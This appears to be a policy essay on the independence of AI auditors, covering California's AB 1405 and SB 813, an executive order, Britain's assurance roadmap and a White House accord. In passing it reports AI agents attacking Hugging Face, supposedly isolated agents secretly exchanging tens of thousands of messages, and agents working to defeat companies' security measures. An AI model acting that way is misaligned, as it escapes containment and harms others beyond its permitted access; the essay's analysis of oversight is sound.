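Rules for AI companies do little unless somebody checks that the companies follow them. Safety researchers who study and test their own employer's models could do this. So could people at outside organisations that test models with the developer's permission, such as METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Auditors required by law would assess whether a company has complied with a statute, much as accountants check the books of listed companies.

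### How employment, access and fees affect independence

A developer's own safety researcher usually sees the most. She can test models the public doesn't know about, read their training records and warn the people who decide when to release them. But her employer sets her pay, controls her computing power and can stop her publishing. If she owns shares, delaying a release may also cost her money. She may still be frank, but outsiders who read only what the company lets her publish can't tell what she left out.

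Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. The developer decides which version of a model they test and for how long, and it can choose a different evaluator next time. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they will keep working with the auditors.

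Developers can also control what evaluators publish. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR has still published findings that embarrass developers. In August 2026 it reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had less to gain from keeping METR quiet.

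Even a government's evaluators can lose access to the models they test. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the British government's AI Security Institute early access to advanced models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026.

A statute can solve the problem of access by making companies let auditors in, but the problem of fees remains if the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an audit firm has five AI developers as clients and makes a profit of 1 on each of them every year. If it loses one client for five years because of a critical report, it loses 5, which is a whole year's profit. An accountancy firm with 200 such clients would lose the same amount, but only 2.5 per cent of its annual profit. Few companies build the most capable AI models, so firms that specialise in auditing them will be closer to the firm with five clients.

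The best evidence on how much an auditor's independence matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and technicians repeated some of their measurements. They were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than checking a judgement that an AI system is safe.

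### California's register of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 regulates anyone who conducts a certain kind of audit, and Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary credential. Mondaq calls California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, although Connecticut and Virginia already had laws on independent verification.

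Under the statute in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that a developer hires to check whether it has followed a legally required safety plan would have to register, but a university team that tests a public chatbot for its own research would not.

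Applicants pay a fee, list the California laws they audit under and any certificates they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words, and file a standard operating procedure. In the procedure, they must name the standards they use and give the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, though they can redact trade secrets. The agency publishes the details with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. The law bans unregistered people from the work, as a licence does, but the state doesn't test applicants or otherwise assess their competence before registering them. Each auditor must make sure its own staff have the skills for the job.

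The conflict-of-interest rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count by itself.
- It may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, built or ran for the company.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.
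- Nobody may work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for whatever is under audit.

Once the audit is over, however, an auditor can join the company the next day. The earlier text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* would have made her wait 12 months. A waiting period is a problem in a field with so few experts, since it may deter good people from auditing at all. But an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to please the company, and KPMG's dealings with staff at the federal audit regulator show the danger of that.

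Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the company a written report on what it found, how to fix any faults, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. The report must also describe anything the auditor could not assess because it lacked evidence or access, which should make it harder for a company to show an auditor very little and then claim a clean result. Neither the auditor nor the company has to publish the report or send it to the state, but the auditor must keep the evidence for ten years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

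Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Officials outside the occupation therefore control discipline, an arrangement that most American doctors and dentists have managed to avoid.

The law gives licensed accountants special treatment. It deems them to meet its rules on independence and reporting if they follow the state's accountancy law and the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the association behind the peer reviews that failed before Enron's collapse. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the AI audit law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. This largely fits Abbott's account of jurisdiction,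 since an older profession has entered a new field and brought its own rules. Accountants have long experience of documenting controls and managing conflicts of interest, but that experience does not qualify them to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### The voluntary credential and its value in court

Under SB 813 the agency can designate an auditor as an *independent verification organisation*. This is a form of certification, because auditors without the title can still do covered audits. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. The agency must at least consider whether an organisation can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. The developer may pay the organisation at market rates, but neither the payment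 nor its size may depend on the result. The organisation can still hope that a favourable report will get it hired again.

The agency must also convene working groups on standards and criteria. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency has to consult consumer groups and trade unions only "as appropriate". Competitors may stop each other from writing a standard that favours one company's methods, but they would all gain from an easy one, just as the architects and engineers who share Colorado's licensing board would gain from easy standards for their own professions.

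Developers don't have to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to do business in California, but they might want an audit because it could help them in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

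The earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) offered developers much more. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have had a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, meaning that a court would have had to assume the developer had been careful unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have come close to the customary care standard in medicine, with private certifiers in place of the defendant's colleagues.

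Under the final wording, a jury can hear about the audit and still decide that a careful developer would have done more, as Judge Hand decided about the tug owners. An audit may even help the injured person: if the auditor found a fault and the company ignored it, her lawyer could try to obtain the report and show it to the jury. A developer that expects a bad report might therefore prefer not to be audited. The provision also has no practical use until the state identifies standards, so it is unlikely to help OpenAI in the lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

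### Who supported the laws and who opposed them

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Citizen Portal reports that the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that investors rely on.

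Some supporters would also gain from the laws. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, sent its founder, Shea Brown, to testify for AB 1405, and he also represented an international association of auditors. A register gives an auditing firm a public mark of legitimacy and makes it harder for rivals that cut corners to compete. Larson's reformers wanted much the same from the state. This self-interest is not a reason to reject the register, because anyone can join by filing the paperwork and following the rules. It would matter much more if the state later added an expensive entry requirement.

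Anthropic and OpenAI were among the supporters too. Three days after Newsom signed the laws, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him, according to the news agency ANI. Their support may well be sincere, but the two laws require little of developers. Neither requires them to undergo an audit, and an audit might help them in court.

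The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its witness, Laura Bennett, told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards and no way to judge auditors' quality, so a register would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that SB 813 could favour particular methods before the field had matured. It also feared that people would expect a state-designated verifier even where another check made more sense. BSA had already opposed AB 1405 in a letter to the state Senate (BSA, 2025).

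These groups represent businesses that auditors might criticise, but ACM, which had no such interest, also feared that a licence for software engineers would imply more assurance than it could provide. The state's notice that it does not endorse any auditor is a weak safeguard against this, because auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements and customers may mistake the number for a seal of approval. Still, waiting for standards to mature would leave developers to decide what counts as an audit.

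BSA also argued that legislators should decide where independent verification is necessary before they regulate the people who do it. Illinois made that decision in July 2026, when it required annual independent audits of major developers of advanced AI, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. California's SB 813 regulates the auditors but leaves audits optional. The state senate approved the bill's final version by 37 votes to none.

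### The executive order and the November recommendations

Governor Newsom soon decided the timetable was too slow. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited recent cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security measures. The Government Operations Agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order does not change the statute, so unregistered auditors can keep working until 2029.

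Under the order, four experts also advised the state on whether the law should put independent auditors inside the leading AI companies and require outsiders to check their safety reports. Three were professors and the fourth, Jason Goldman, had been an early product leader at Google and Twitter, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The panel thus had no current employees of AI developers, unlike SB 813's working groups.

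An auditor who works inside a company will notice things that a visitor misses, such as a test that the staff quietly dropped. She may also make friends there and begin to see delays as the staff see them. Rotating auditors between companies would reduce this risk, but each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November and went well beyond September's laws. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to have their models independently tested throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards. Verification organisations would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or expertise. They would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their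 unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is one of the most useful proposals. An assigned auditor does not have to please the company to be hired again, and the company cannot choose a lenient one. Assignment would work best if companies also paid their audit fees into a common fund. Officials would then have to assign auditors who understood the systems they were auditing, and make sure that auditors did not try to please the officials instead.

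The recommendations are not binding. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

### Britain's code and certificate

The British government has tried to develop the occupation before regulating it. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) concerns *AI assurance*, a broad term for measuring and evaluating AI systems and telling others whether they can trust them. The government planned to bring together professional bodies, standards organisations and others to write a voluntary code of ethics. They would also describe the skills that assurance work needs and the information companies should give their assessors. Certification or registration of individual professionals could follow.

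This reverses Wilensky's typical sequence, in which the formal code came last, and has the advantage of showing the public what members promise before the state gives them any privileges. The certificate would also belong to a person, not a firm, so an assessor could keep it if she left an employer who wanted a more favorable report. California's rules, by contrast, apply mostly to the firm.

But a voluntary code gives nobody the power to inspect a model, so the agreed list of information will help an assessor whose client wants a thorough review but will be of little help when a client refuses to hand anything over. The plan also gives professional bodies a large part in writing the standards. Although the government started it, it is therefore closer to self-regulation than California's scheme.

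The Dumfries House Principles, a later British initiative, are vaguer still. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles convened in Scotland. According to IT-Online (2026), they call for human accountability and caution with the most advanced AI but do not prescribe any system of regulation. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now had to put the principles into practice by being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

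### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a dedicated board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Mondaq describes the federal approach as favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight.

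The accord is self-regulation by companies, not by a profession. It creates no licence that an auditor could lose and no code of conduct that a safety researcher could cite against her employer. California's conflict-of-interest rules would not automatically apply either, because an audit that checks only whether a company has kept its promises to the White House does not assess compliance with state law. A developer could therefore have one auditor who must follow the state's rules and another who need not, and describe both as independent.

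The accord may still be useful if the threat of government enforcement makes companies stricter with themselves, as in the model by DeMarzo and his co-authors. The federal government has made little threat of enforcement, but Illinois already requires audits and California may follow. Companies that want to keep other states from requiring audits have a reason to make their voluntary ones look rigorous, and making some of them rigorous may be the easiest way to do so.

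### Employees and scientists who asked for outsiders

Many people in AI have invited outside scrutiny, which a theory of social closure would not predict. Employees of AI companies addressed the public directly in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, a step the early medical codes would have discouraged.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published a letter calling for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The scientists asked developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first and put them under independent oversight. They also proposed a register of serious security incidents, which the body should eventually make public, and argued that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough.

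American police union leaders, by contrast, opposed civilian review boards. The comparison is a little unfair to the police, because a university scientist can ask for oversight of AI companies without expecting to be investigated herself. An international body would also need to hire people with the signatories' expertise. The field is also divided. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures. But even if LeCun is right, an outside investigator would be useful, because engineering failures such as the Hyatt Regency collapse also need investigating.

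The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects staff at developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with power to act that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

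The law therefore gives safety researchers a protection the BART engineers lacked, though a fairly narrow one. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A researcher who finds a fault that might kill five people would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection does not cover warnings to journalists. It also excludes former employees and contractors, including outside evaluators hired by a developer, though the November recommendations would add both groups.

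AB 1405's whistleblower clause protects an auditor's employees when they report that the auditor has broken the audit law, for example by hiding a conflict of interest. It does not protect them for revealing what they learned about the developer.

### How the same standards could keep critics out

California's present rules exclude few critics. A professor, journalist or hobbyist who finds a way to make a chatbot misbehave can publish it without registering. It is unclear whether a research group must register if a charity pays it to examine whether a company's safety controls satisfy state law, because the group would be assessing those controls on somebody else's behalf. The agency can write regulations, and it could remove the doubt with one sentence exempting research for publication.

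A more likely problem is that companies will use the credential as a reason to turn other people away. A developer that already admits one designated verifier can tell an academic that it takes independent testing seriously and does not need her. BSA fears that the public would come to expect a state-designated verifier, and people may also stop listening to anyone without the title. The state could prevent some of this by giving unaffiliated researchers their own access. The November panel's proposal to fund CalCompute, a public computing project, through a surcharge on companies' audit fees would at least help academics who cannot afford to run large tests.

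If a compulsory licence for verifiers required several years of experience in testing the most advanced models, nearly everyone who qualified would have worked for a developer or with a developer's permission. The companies' strongest critics would be the least likely to qualify. A licence that tested whether applicants could find faults planted in a model would be fairer, because somebody who had never worked in the industry could pass.

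Confidentiality terms can stop people who do have access from reporting what they find. AB 1405 no longer includes a clause that would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but a developer can still put such a ban in the contract. Companies have some good reasons to do so, since a report on how to get past a model's safeguards might help a criminal, and rivals would like to know how a company trains its systems. But the same contract can hide a finding that is merely embarrassing. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release them from these terms.

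SB 813 handles secrets better than most contracts do. A verification organisation can redact parts of its annual report to the state to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The report covers the organisation's methods and funding but not its findings about particular companies. The same approach would work for those findings. Regulators could see everything, as the November panel recommends, and the public could at least learn that a section was missing.

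The hardest problem is that the field is small. People move between a handful of developers and the organisations that evaluate them, so an auditor may be judging the work of a former colleague or a possible future boss. AB 1405 covers recent jobs and financial interests, but no rule can cover every friendship. Some biases also work against the audited company. An auditor who holds valuable shares in a former employer has a reason to be harsh on its competitor, and a regulator who checked only for ties to the audited company would miss that conflict.

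In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models and published the results, including some unflattering ones. This went better than Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen, but both AI companies had volunteered, and either could have refused to do it again if the other had been too harsh. When only a few people understand the work well enough to review it, the state may have to let them review each other. It can still choose who reviews whom, pay the reviewers from a common fund and have someone else repeat a sample of the tests.
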